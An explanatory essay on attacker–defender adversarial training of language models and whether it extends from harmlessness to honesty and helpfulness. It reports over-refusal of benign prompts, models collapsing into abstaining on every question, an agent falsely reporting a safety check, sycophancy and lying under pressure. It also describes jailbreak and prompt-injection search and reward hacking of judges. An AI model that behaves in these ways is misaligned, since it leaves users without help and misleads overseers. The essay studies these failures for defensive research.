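# Can attacker–defender training make language models honest and helpful, and not only harmless?

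## How attacker–defender training works and why it began with harmful output

Attacker–defender training is a method for making language models fail less often. One model, the attacker, searches for prompts that make a second model, the defender, give a bad answer. Developers then train the defender on what the search finds. Most groups using the method have targeted one kind of bad answer, harmful output, such as abuse of a group of people or instructions for a crime.

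### The vocabulary

A language model continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. The text that a user or developer supplies is the prompt. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities the model's policy.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces an answer, the answer gets a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess. Conversation has no such rules, so developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and train another model, a reward model, to predict those preferences. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A classifier has a narrower job than a reward model. It sorts text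 into categories, such as harmful and harmless. In attacker–defender training, the judge decides whether an answer failed. It can be a classifier, a reward model or a general language model with suitable instructions.

The phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described what they wanted from an assistant. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses as much confidence as its accuracy warrants, and does not mislead people about itself. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and declines to assist with dangerous acts. These aims can conflict, since an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful.

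### From finding failures to training on them

Red-teaming means searching for prompts that break a model, and it doesn't change the model by itself. In PAIR, a widely used automated attack, an attacking model proposes a prompt, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt, often succeeding within twenty tries. This produces a list of failures, which a developer can use to measure how robust the model is. Training starts only when someone uses those failures to update the target. The old prompts then stop working, and the search has to begin again.

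Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trace the automated search for attacks to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with rewards from a toxicity classifier. They kept the target model fixed. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people write the attacks. Developers can train models on these attacks, but they cover only the weaknesses that people found in the models available at the time.

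In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker and the target in alternating rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. One reward model then scored every answer for safety, and another scored it for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, while answers that scored well on both measures became training data for the target. The helpfulness score matters because a refusal can be safe but unhelpful. In one of their examples, a refusal with no explanation scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the procedure left it out.

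After four rounds, the model gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts up to 84.7% less often than a model with only limited safety training. Helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth. Most of the final scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, although Ge and colleagues had human annotators check the main results.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

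In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the alternation with a method called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles under different instructions and every update changes attacker and defender together. Researchers call this self-play.

A round begins with a seed prompt. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public collection, half of them harmful requests and half benign requests that resemble harmful ones in form. The model first follows the attacker's instructions to rewrite the seed. It should make harmful seeds stealthier without changing their aim, and make benign seeds look suspicious while keeping them innocent. The same model then follows the defender's instructions to answer the rewritten prompt. In each role it begins by writing out private reasoning,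 which the other role never sees and the judge does not score. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so that the defender is also trained on plain requests.

The judge is WildGuard, an existing safety classifier with seven billion parameters. It gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These verdicts determine two rewards. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or complying with a benign one, and loses that amount for complying with a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's rewards are the exact opposite, which makes the game zero-sum. Liu and colleagues leave both amounts adjustable. The outcomes below are for both amounts set to 1, as an illustration.

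| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Responds without refusing, but harmlessly | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful content | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Complies, harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
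| Benign | Complies, with harmful content | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a harmful seed might ask for a program to delete government files. The attacker rewrites the request so that its purpose is harder to spot, and WildGuard labels the rewritten request harmful. If the defender refuses, it earns 1 for a harmless answer and 1 for a correct refusal, and the attacker loses 2. If the defender writes the program, it loses 2 and the attacker earns 2. If the defender only discusses file permissions in general terms, neither refusing nor helping, it ends with 0.

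The matching benign seed is a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker makes it look like an attempt to bypass a safeguard, but the request remains innocent. A defender that writes the program scores 2. One that refuses scores 0 overall, because its answer was harmless but refused a legitimate request. The attacker then scores 0 instead of −2.

The game also has two smaller rewards. Both roles are rewarded for following the required format, and the attacker is rewarded when its rewritten prompt keeps the seed's label. Without the second reward, the attacker could gain by turning benign seeds into harmful prompts or harmful seeds into benign ones. An attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender tended to do this, and only about 60% of its rewrites stayed faithful to the seed.

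After each batch, the algorithm updates the shared parameters. It normalises each role's rewards separately because the same parameters have to learn from opposite signals. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues also mix in 30,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples, answered by the original model, because training on the game alone made the model worse at conversation. A full run takes about two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

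### Why the game needs benign seeds

If every seed were harmful, a defender could score the maximum of 2 in every round by refusing everything, and it would gain nothing by reading the prompt. With an equal mix of harmful and benign seeds, refusing everything averages 1 per round, complying with everything averages 0, and telling the two kinds of prompt apart averages 2. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the method's authors also explains that the defender loses by refusing a benign prompt as well as by saying something harmful.

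Over-refusal happens in practice. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested a different defence, latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. It cut harmful answers to very low levels, but Llama 3.1 8B then answered only 0.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%.

In the game, the defender can still refuse any prompt, and a refusal never counts as harmful. The theorem that Liu and colleagues offer in support of their method depends on this fallback response.

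### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. They tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attacks that adapt to the model.

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender, measured by how much the prompts differ in meaning. GPT-4o also sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker facing a fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of cases, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

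The headline safety result is a fall in attack success of up to 95%. That figure matches Llama's results on undisguised harmful requests, where the success rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On fixed sets of disguised attacks, the four models with ordinary safety training improved by 33% to 68%. These gains are large, but many attacks still succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen gave harmful answers to 37% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, down from 74%. Gains against live attacks varied more. PAIR's success rate against the same model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while a multi-turn attack called X-Teaming still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

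It is less clear how much of this comes from the moving attacker. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks, with the same supplementary examples. The moving attacker helped the largest Qwen a good deal (37% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 51% for the fixed set). For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the gap on that test was smaller (49% compared with 57%), and there was practically no gap on HarmBench, another standard set of attacks.

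Two results suggest that the gains did not come from reward hacking, in which a model raises the judge's score by exploiting the judge's errors. Attack success also fell under judges not used in training, and a model trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, still improved when WildGuard scored it.

Training that rewarded only harmlessness and correct refusal barely changed the four ordinary models' truthfulness, but it made them somewhat worse at following instructions. Their scores rose or fell by at most one percentage point on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. All four scored six to nine points lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions about format and length.

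### AdvGame: two models and a different game

Using one model for both roles saves memory but has drawn criticism. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that sharing parameters entangles the two objectives, and that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is therefore an unsafe defender. The defender's tendency to refuse can also carry over to the attacker. In Self-RedTeam's Llama runs, the attacker refused about a quarter of the rewriting jobs, whereas the Qwen attackers almost never did. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also criticize self-play between instances of one model in *The Attacker in the Mirror*.

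Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore train two separate models in a system called AdvGame, and they drop the zero-sum rule. They argue that if the attacker gets the opposite of the defender's reward, it can win too easily by provoking gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, gibberish from the defender earns the attacker nothing. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one, so it has to make harmful prompts look benign and benign prompts look harmful.

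The verdict also becomes a comparison. The defender writes two answers to each prompt, and the judge picks the better one without scoring either. The judge prefers the more compliant answer on a benign seed and the better deflection on a harmful one, where a deflection is a reply that offers safe information related to the request. The judge is an off-the-shelf language model with written instructions for each kind of comparison. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent absolute scores but rather better at choosing between two answers.

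They compared their models with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. For Self-RedTeam, they used the published Qwen model and trained a Llama version from the public code. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Arena-Hard score (general usefulness) | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
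| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 33.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 41.0 | 69.9 |

Qwen's results are close to what one would hope for. Far fewer attacks succeeded, its answers to ordinary questions improved, and needless refusals rose slightly. Llama's scores on ordinary questions rose too, but it now refuses about three in ten innocent prompts that look suspicious, even though benign seeds reduce over-refusal.

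AdvGame's ablations, which change one component at a time, suggest that the judge mattered more than the attacker. When the attacker learned only the output format and never improved at attacking, the attack success rate barely changed on HarmBench (5.1% against 4.7%) but roughly doubled on WildJailbreak, to 16.6%. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers, the rates rose more, to 14.1% on HarmBench and 30.8% on WildJailbreak. During that run the judge's own scores had looked better than before, which Paulus and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking.

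### Scaling up and keeping attacks varied

The experiments above use small models and modest budgets, but OpenAI has since run the method at commercial scale. In *GPT-Red*, published in July, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, which are texts planted in an email or web page to take over a model while it works on a user's task.

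Self-play stayed stable in their tests. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack and recovered once the attacker found another. The defender's robustness to attacks outside its training set rose almost steadily and ended higher than when the attackers did not learn. Later attackers were also better at breaking nearly every earlier version of the defender, so they had not just specialised in their latest opponent. But with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses prevented this, since no single trick worked on all of them.

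Smaller groups also report that attacks become repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose, but Bullwinkel's group got it to work, partly by training the attacker alone first. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. With a larger attacker, the attack success rate on HarmBench against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The defender still answered 93.6% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, down from 95.6% before training. But the attacks narrowed to a few framings as training went on.

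In *DACE* (November 2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues described a second problem besides this one: as the attacker moves on to new tricks, the defender can lose its resistance to old ones. To counter the first problem, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack and give the attacker extra reward for filling sparse cells. To counter the second, they store attacks that once worked and replay those most likely to work again. The defender still gets the two rewards from Self-RedTeam, one for harmless answers and one for correct refusals.

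### Where the verdicts come from

Self-RedTeam's 26,000 seeds require tens of thousands of verdicts within a few hours, far more than people could supply. Harmful output suited the method because an automatic judge was already available. Perez and colleagues had a toxicity classifier, Liu and colleagues had WildGuard, and Yu and colleagues had Qwen3Guard. Ge and colleagues trained their two reward models before the first round began. AdvGame instead uses Qwen or Llama as a judge with written instructions, Microsoft uses GPT-4.1 in the same way, and OpenAI uses a mixture of language models, rubrics (written scoring criteria) and simple programs. These judges can usually work from the prompt and the answer, or from a record of what the model did, without looking up whether a claim is true. In every case the ability to recognise a failure came from outside the game, and the attacker's role was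 to find prompts on which the judge would report one.

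## What the safety guarantee assumes about the objective

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in their game reach an equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's average score below that of a refusal, which gives a reason to expect safe behaviour. The proof relies on the model always being able to refuse. Whether the result extends to honesty or helpfulness depends on what response, if any, could replace refusal in the proof.

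### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's version of the game, the judge gives each answer a single score between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores 0 or more, depending on its quality. A bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but of little use. The defender tries to raise the average score, and the attacker tries to lower it.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The attacker's strategy is how often it sends each prompt. The defender's strategy is how it would answer every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

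Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0. The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, and call the defender's average score V.
2. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0 whatever the attacker sent. At an equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so V is already at least 0.
3. Suppose some prompt draws a score below 0 from this defender. The attacker could switch to sending only that prompt, and the defender's average would drop from V to something negative.
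4. That switch would benefit the attacker, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so "score" here means an average over the answers a model might give to one prompt. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that a defender can therefore satisfy the theorem and still sometimes give harmful answers. For example, a defender that gave an excellent answer (+1) 60% of the time and a harmful one (−1) 40% of the time would satisfy it with an average of 0.2.

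A stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, closes the gap by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, not only those the attacker sends. If such a defender sometimes gave an answer that scored below the best available, it could raise its average score by giving the best one instead. So every answer it gives has the top score for that prompt, which is at least 0 because the defender can refuse.

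This second proof does not involve the attacker. Paulus and colleagues likewise observe that the best possible defender in AdvGame is the same whatever the attacker does. In both cases, the attacker is useful in practice because it finds the prompts on which the defender still falls short.

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

- The judge is right. The theorem is about scores, and a score of 0 or more means a safe answer only if the judge recognises harm. If the judge overlooked harmful content in some format, a defender could produce that content at equilibrium.
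- A fallback response exists for every prompt. Step 2 needs an answer that the defender can give to anything without counting as a failure.
- The worst case is what matters. The theorem puts a floor under the score on every prompt, and it gives no information about how far above the floor the answers are.
- Training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues are explicit that they describe a property of the equilibrium and do not promise that training will arrive there.

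The last premise is doubtful. Wen and colleagues say that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models because the number of possible texts is so large, so they approximate one. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), an earlier study of adversarial training for web-browsing agents, states that training several agents together with the usual gradient methods is not guaranteed to converge and often does not.

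Self-RedTeam's own results support the same conclusion. During training, the defender's answers were harmless almost 100% of the time against its own attacker, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it was approaching the safe region. But when they tested the three trained Qwen models against other automated attacks, PAIR still succeeded on 11% to 19% of targets and AutoDAN, which optimises the wording of a prompt, on 11% to 45%. Both methods send a single prompt, so they fall within the theorem's scope. These successes are compatible with a Nash equilibrium, which limits only the average score on each prompt. At a subgame perfect equilibrium with an accurate judge, both success rates would be zero. Resisting one attacker is therefore weak evidence that training has reached a subgame perfect equilibrium.

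### What the extra rewards do to the guarantee

Self-RedTeam's two smaller rewards, for format and for preserving the seed's label, are not zero-sum, so the proof doesn't apply directly to the game that Liu and colleagues train on. In an appendix, they suggest treating these rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. Under those rules the game is zero-sum again, and they argue that the theorem holds unchanged.

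Nobody can impose strict rules on a neural network, so the training penalises violations instead. As the penalties grow without limit, the penalised game becomes the game with strict rules. When the penalties are large but finite, the penalised game's solution lies within a bounded distance of the strict game's equilibrium. This connects the theory to the algorithm reasonably well, though it still assumes that training finds the solution.

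The appendix also creates a small problem for the proof. One of its suggested rules is that the defender must not refuse benign prompts, which rules out the defender in step 2 that refuses everything. The proof can be repaired by using a defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives harmless answers to benign ones, because this defender obeys the rules and never scores below 0. But unlike a defender that refuses everything, it has to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, which is what the training is supposed to teach. The guarantee also then covers only prompts that an attacker that follows the rules could send.

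### Truthfulness: a guarantee that silence satisfies

If the judge looks for false statements instead of harmful ones, "I don't know" can take the place of refusal. *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to be truthful, scores answers this way, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The theorem holds unchanged with these scores, so at an equilibrium no question leads to a negative average score.

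This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. Answering therefore beats abstaining whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, and a defender that is wrong 40% of the time on some question still meets the guarantee. A developer can demand more confidence by raising the penalty. For example, if a wrong answer loses 9 points, answering beats abstaining only above 90% confidence. Wen and colleagues' stricter version doesn't help much, because it assumes that the defender can pick out the top-scoring answer. That assumption holds when the top-scoring answer is a refusal, which any model can produce, but it may fail when the defender has to identify a correct answer.

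A model can also meet the guarantee by never answering anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model can even be at equilibrium in the attacker–defender game, for example when the attacker always sends the same question and the defender has less than an even chance of getting it right. The defender can't score higher by answering, and the attacker can't push the score below 0 by switching questions, because the defender would abstain on those too.

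The subgame perfect equilibrium excludes this outcome because it requires the defender to answer the questions it can. Training can reach that equilibrium only if someone keeps asking those questions, and an attacker that gains from low scores has no reason to ask them.

Models drift towards abstaining in practice, even without an attacker. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*KARL*, 2026) trained small models with several reward schemes on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They report that under the +1, 0, −1 scheme, models often ended up abstaining on every question. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, are less extreme but show the same tendency.

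| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prompt tells the model to abstain when unsure) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| +1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Qwen2.5 7B went further under the +1, 0, −1 scheme, abstaining on 83.0% of the questions and answering 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training. *TruthRL* reports more favourable results with the same reward. Abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, so the collapse into abstention is not inevitable.

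Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to how the training algorithm compares answers. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstentions score above average in every such group, so the algorithm reinforces them. Once the model abstains every time, all the answers in a group score the same and the model stops learning.

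Their remedy, KARL, checks each group of answers against a reference answer. If at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, and abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. KARL first trains on part of the data with a simpler reward that scores both abstentions and errors 0, which keeps the model from abstaining too early.

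In the theorem's terms, KARL removes the fallback on questions that the model can answer. The benign seeds in Self-RedTeam have a similar effect, since training on them penalizes needless refusal. But Self-RedTeam's classifier can label a new prompt as harmful or benign by reading it, whereas whether a model can answer a question depends on the correct answer and on the model. Gao and colleagues had reference answers for every training question. An attacker that invents new questions doesn't supply reference answers, so someone else has to determine which questions the defender should have been able to answer.

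### Helpfulness: the problem of impossible prompts

Helpfulness has no fallback response. A refusal fails the user, and so does "I don't know" when the user wanted a working program. An attacker rewarded for low scores can therefore win by asking for something nobody could supply or by sending meaningless words.

Researchers encountered this problem in reinforcement learning before they applied such games to language models. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied an adversary that builds mazes for another agent to solve. When the adversary's only aim was to minimise the agent's reward, it had an incentive to wall off the goal, and the agent could learn nothing from such a maze.

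Something similar appeared when Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one language model write instructions and then follow them, rewarding the writing role when the responses scored low. After 500 rounds, a sample instruction asked how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, a sample asked for a working submarine that could reach a depth of 100 metres with a single 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, one asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The writing role's prompt had prohibited requests that a language model cannot carry out. Three samples don't show how common such requests were, but they are consistent with a reward for low-scoring responses.

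The theorem can be generalised to show what part of the guarantee still holds in this case. The generalisation below is derived from Liu and colleagues' proof but is not one of their results.

For each prompt x, let b(x) be the best average score the defender could get on it, and let v be the lowest b(x) over all the prompts the attacker may send. A defender that gave its best answer to every prompt would score at least v whatever the attacker did, so its equilibrium score V is at least v. The attacker can also hold the defender's average down to v by sending only the prompt with the lowest b(x), so V equals v. At an equilibrium, every prompt scores at least v, because if one scored below v, the attacker would switch to sending only that prompt.

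The guaranteed score, v, is therefore the best achievable score on the worst prompt. For harmlessness, v is at least 0 because the model can refuse, which gives Theorem 1. For helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10, a single prompt on which every answer scores 0 lowers v to 0, and any model meets that guarantee.

The equilibrium also stops constraining the defender. If the attacker sends only the impossible prompt, every answer scores the same, so the defender can't improve its score by changing strategy. The attacker can't do better either, because the score is already the lowest possible. Any defender, even an untrained one, is then part of a Nash equilibrium.

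Impossible requests arguably do have good answers, such as explaining why the submarine can't be built or asking what a garbled message was supposed to mean. If a judge gave such replies a decent score, the defender would again have a fallback for impossible prompts. But the defender could then describe difficult requests as impossible too, and the judge would have to know which ones really were, which is the same difficulty as with abstention.

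The other way to restore the guarantee is to change what the attacker may send or what it is rewarded for. Since v depends only on the permitted prompts, restricting the attacker to feasible requests raises v. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the best reward obtainable on a task and the reward the agent gets. Regret is zero on an impossible task. After some of their runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", Kuba and colleagues added a score for the quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards. They found that training then stayed stable, but the game was no longer zero-sum, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it.

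### When one failure is too many

Even with a suitable fallback, the policy with the best worst-case score may not be the one a developer wants. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A worst-case rule ranks policies by their lowest score, so it picks the policy that always scores 0. An average-case rule picks the other policy unless the second environment is overwhelmingly more likely. For truthfulness, the worst-case rule can favour a model that never answers over one that answers thousands of questions correctly but is wrong slightly more often than right on a single obscure question.

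A worst-case rule makes sense when no number of good answers could make up for one bad one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted systems that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use, and they chose a deliberately simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Human contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some using a tool that suggested word substitutions, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these examples.

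Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary story continuations, the classifier missed two or three injuries out of 2,447 both before and after, so the training did not measurably change the rate of ordinary failures, which was already very low. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that doubling the time is far from eliminating failures.

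In their system, the classifier could also reject a sentence and have the language model try again. It rejected more than half of the proposed sentences with almost no loss of quality, because a story can continue in many harmless ways. A factual question usually has one right answer, so a filter that strict would leave most questions unanswered.

Some failures of honesty do resemble Ziegler's catastrophes. A wrong drug dose can kill a patient. Gao and colleagues mention medicine and law as fields where even minor factual errors can cause harm. An AI agent that falsely reports having run a safety check may also do damage that its later honesty can't undo. In such cases the model often has a fallback with little downside, such as declining to give a dose and sending the user to a pharmacist.

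Most factual errors, such as a wrong date for a minor battle, are nuisances, and users care about how often these come up in the questions they ask. Hardly anyone looks for a phrasing that makes a model get a date wrong, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon will look for the one phrasing that works and may share it, so a single weak spot can matter a great deal. For most factual errors, training against the worst prompt would focus on questions that few people ask, and it could make the model more hesitant on common ones.

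The harm from sycophancy depends on who is asking. Overpraising a mediocre poem does little harm, so a developer would reasonably care about the overall rate, as with wrong dates. But suppose a user in the middle of a psychotic episode writes that they have stopped taking their medication because it was poisoning them, and asks whether that was right. A single agreeable answer could contribute to a disaster, and candid answers to other users would not make up for it.

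This reply is convincing for some users and some subjects, but it doesn't make sycophancy as a whole a worst-case problem. Ziegler and colleagues' definition of a high-stakes setting combines a measure of average performance with a separate list of failures that must never happen, which suggests a way to handle both kinds of case. A developer could apply the worst-case rule to conversations about medication or self-harm and assess the rest by average performance. The attacker would then have to stay within the high-stakes conversations, and the judge would have to recognise them from a few lines of text, in which a vulnerable user may not mention being vulnerable.

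## What a judge must know to score honesty or helpfulness

Honesty and helpfulness seem harder to judge than harmlessness, which is one reason to doubt that attacker–defender training extends to them. A small classifier can recognise abuse, but a judge may need expertise to catch subtle factual errors or assess professional advice. To catch a lie or a sycophantic answer, a judge mainly needs information that the conversation doesn't contain, such as how the model answers the same question when nobody is pressing it. A more capable judge reading the same text would still lack that information.

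### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and sycophancy

To score truthfulness, a judge compares the answer with the facts. An answer is honest if the model says what it believes and doesn't create a false impression, so scoring honesty requires knowing what the model believes. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of a hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be right. Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit the user's apparent wishes or views when these give no reason to change it. To detect it, a judge needs to know what the model would have told a user with different views.

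Although a single answer can be false or dishonest, a judge needs many answers to tell whether a model is well calibrated or knows when to abstain. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave models 2,104 short factual questions to answer without a search engine. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more of them correctly than GPT-5 did (57.0% compared with 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and was right more often on those it attempted (64.3% compared with 58.2%).

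Adversarial search is also a poor way to test or train calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. An attacker that searches for confident errors will report those wrong answers and ignore the nine in ten that are right, and training on its findings would make the model underconfident. A fair test of calibration needs questions chosen without regard to how the model does on them.

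### What the prompt and answer leave out

The table lists what a judge needs for each kind of failure, with an example that the text alone doesn't settle.

| Failure | What the judge needs besides the prompt and answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Usually little, sometimes who is speaking to whom | A slur that a group uses about itself |
| Factual error | Knowledge of the subject, or a reliable source | A plausible but wrong boiling point |
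| Lying | What the model believes | A false sales figure that the model may or may not know to be false |
| Sycophancy | The answer another user would have received, and whether this user gave a reason to change it | Warm praise for a business plan |
| Broken instruction | A way to check each requirement, such as a program that counts words | A summary "in exactly 150 words" |
| Unhelpful advice | What the user is trying to achieve, and whether the advice would work | Correct repair steps for the wrong model of boiler |

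A reply can be accurate but dishonest. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has been in an accident, and the chatbot replies that the car passed its safety inspection last month. If the dealer's instructions to the chatbot mention a crash, the reply is dishonest, although a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it. To score honesty, the judge has to see those instructions and work out what the buyer will conclude.

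A sincere mistake is the reverse case. Cheng and colleagues used a question about the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical that boils at about 206 °C. A model that says 180 °C whenever anyone asks is wrong but isn't lying. A judge of truthfulness should mark it down, but a judge of honesty shouldn't, because the model could avoid the penalty only by learning more chemistry or by not answering.

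Changing an answer can also be right. Suppose a model calls a bridge design safe and the user objects. The model should change its answer if the user points out that it misread the load table, but doing so is sycophantic if the user merely insists. Its reply might be identical in both cases, so the judge has to assess the objection, which can take as much engineering knowledge as the original question did.

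### How MASK separates belief from statement

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a four-step test for lying that doesn't depend on what the model knows. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes in order to be believed. By "belief" they mean only the answer the model gives consistently when it is under no pressure.

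1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for a client whom the facts embarrass.
2. Under neutral instructions, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
3. A language model acting as judge reduces each answer to a value, such as "11.4%" for the US poverty rate in 2020, or notes that the answer doesn't commit to one.
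4. An ordinary program compares the values.

The judge in step 3 only has to read what each answer claims, not decide whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues considered having a judge compare the statement and the belief directly, but this proved unreliable.

The possible results look like this for the poverty rate, where 11.4% is correct. The other figures are invented.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Verdict on honesty |
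|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | Lie |
| 9% | 9% | No | Honest |
| 9% | 11.4% | No | Lie, although the statement is true |
| 11.4% | Gives no figure | Yes | Evasive, which doesn't count as a lie |

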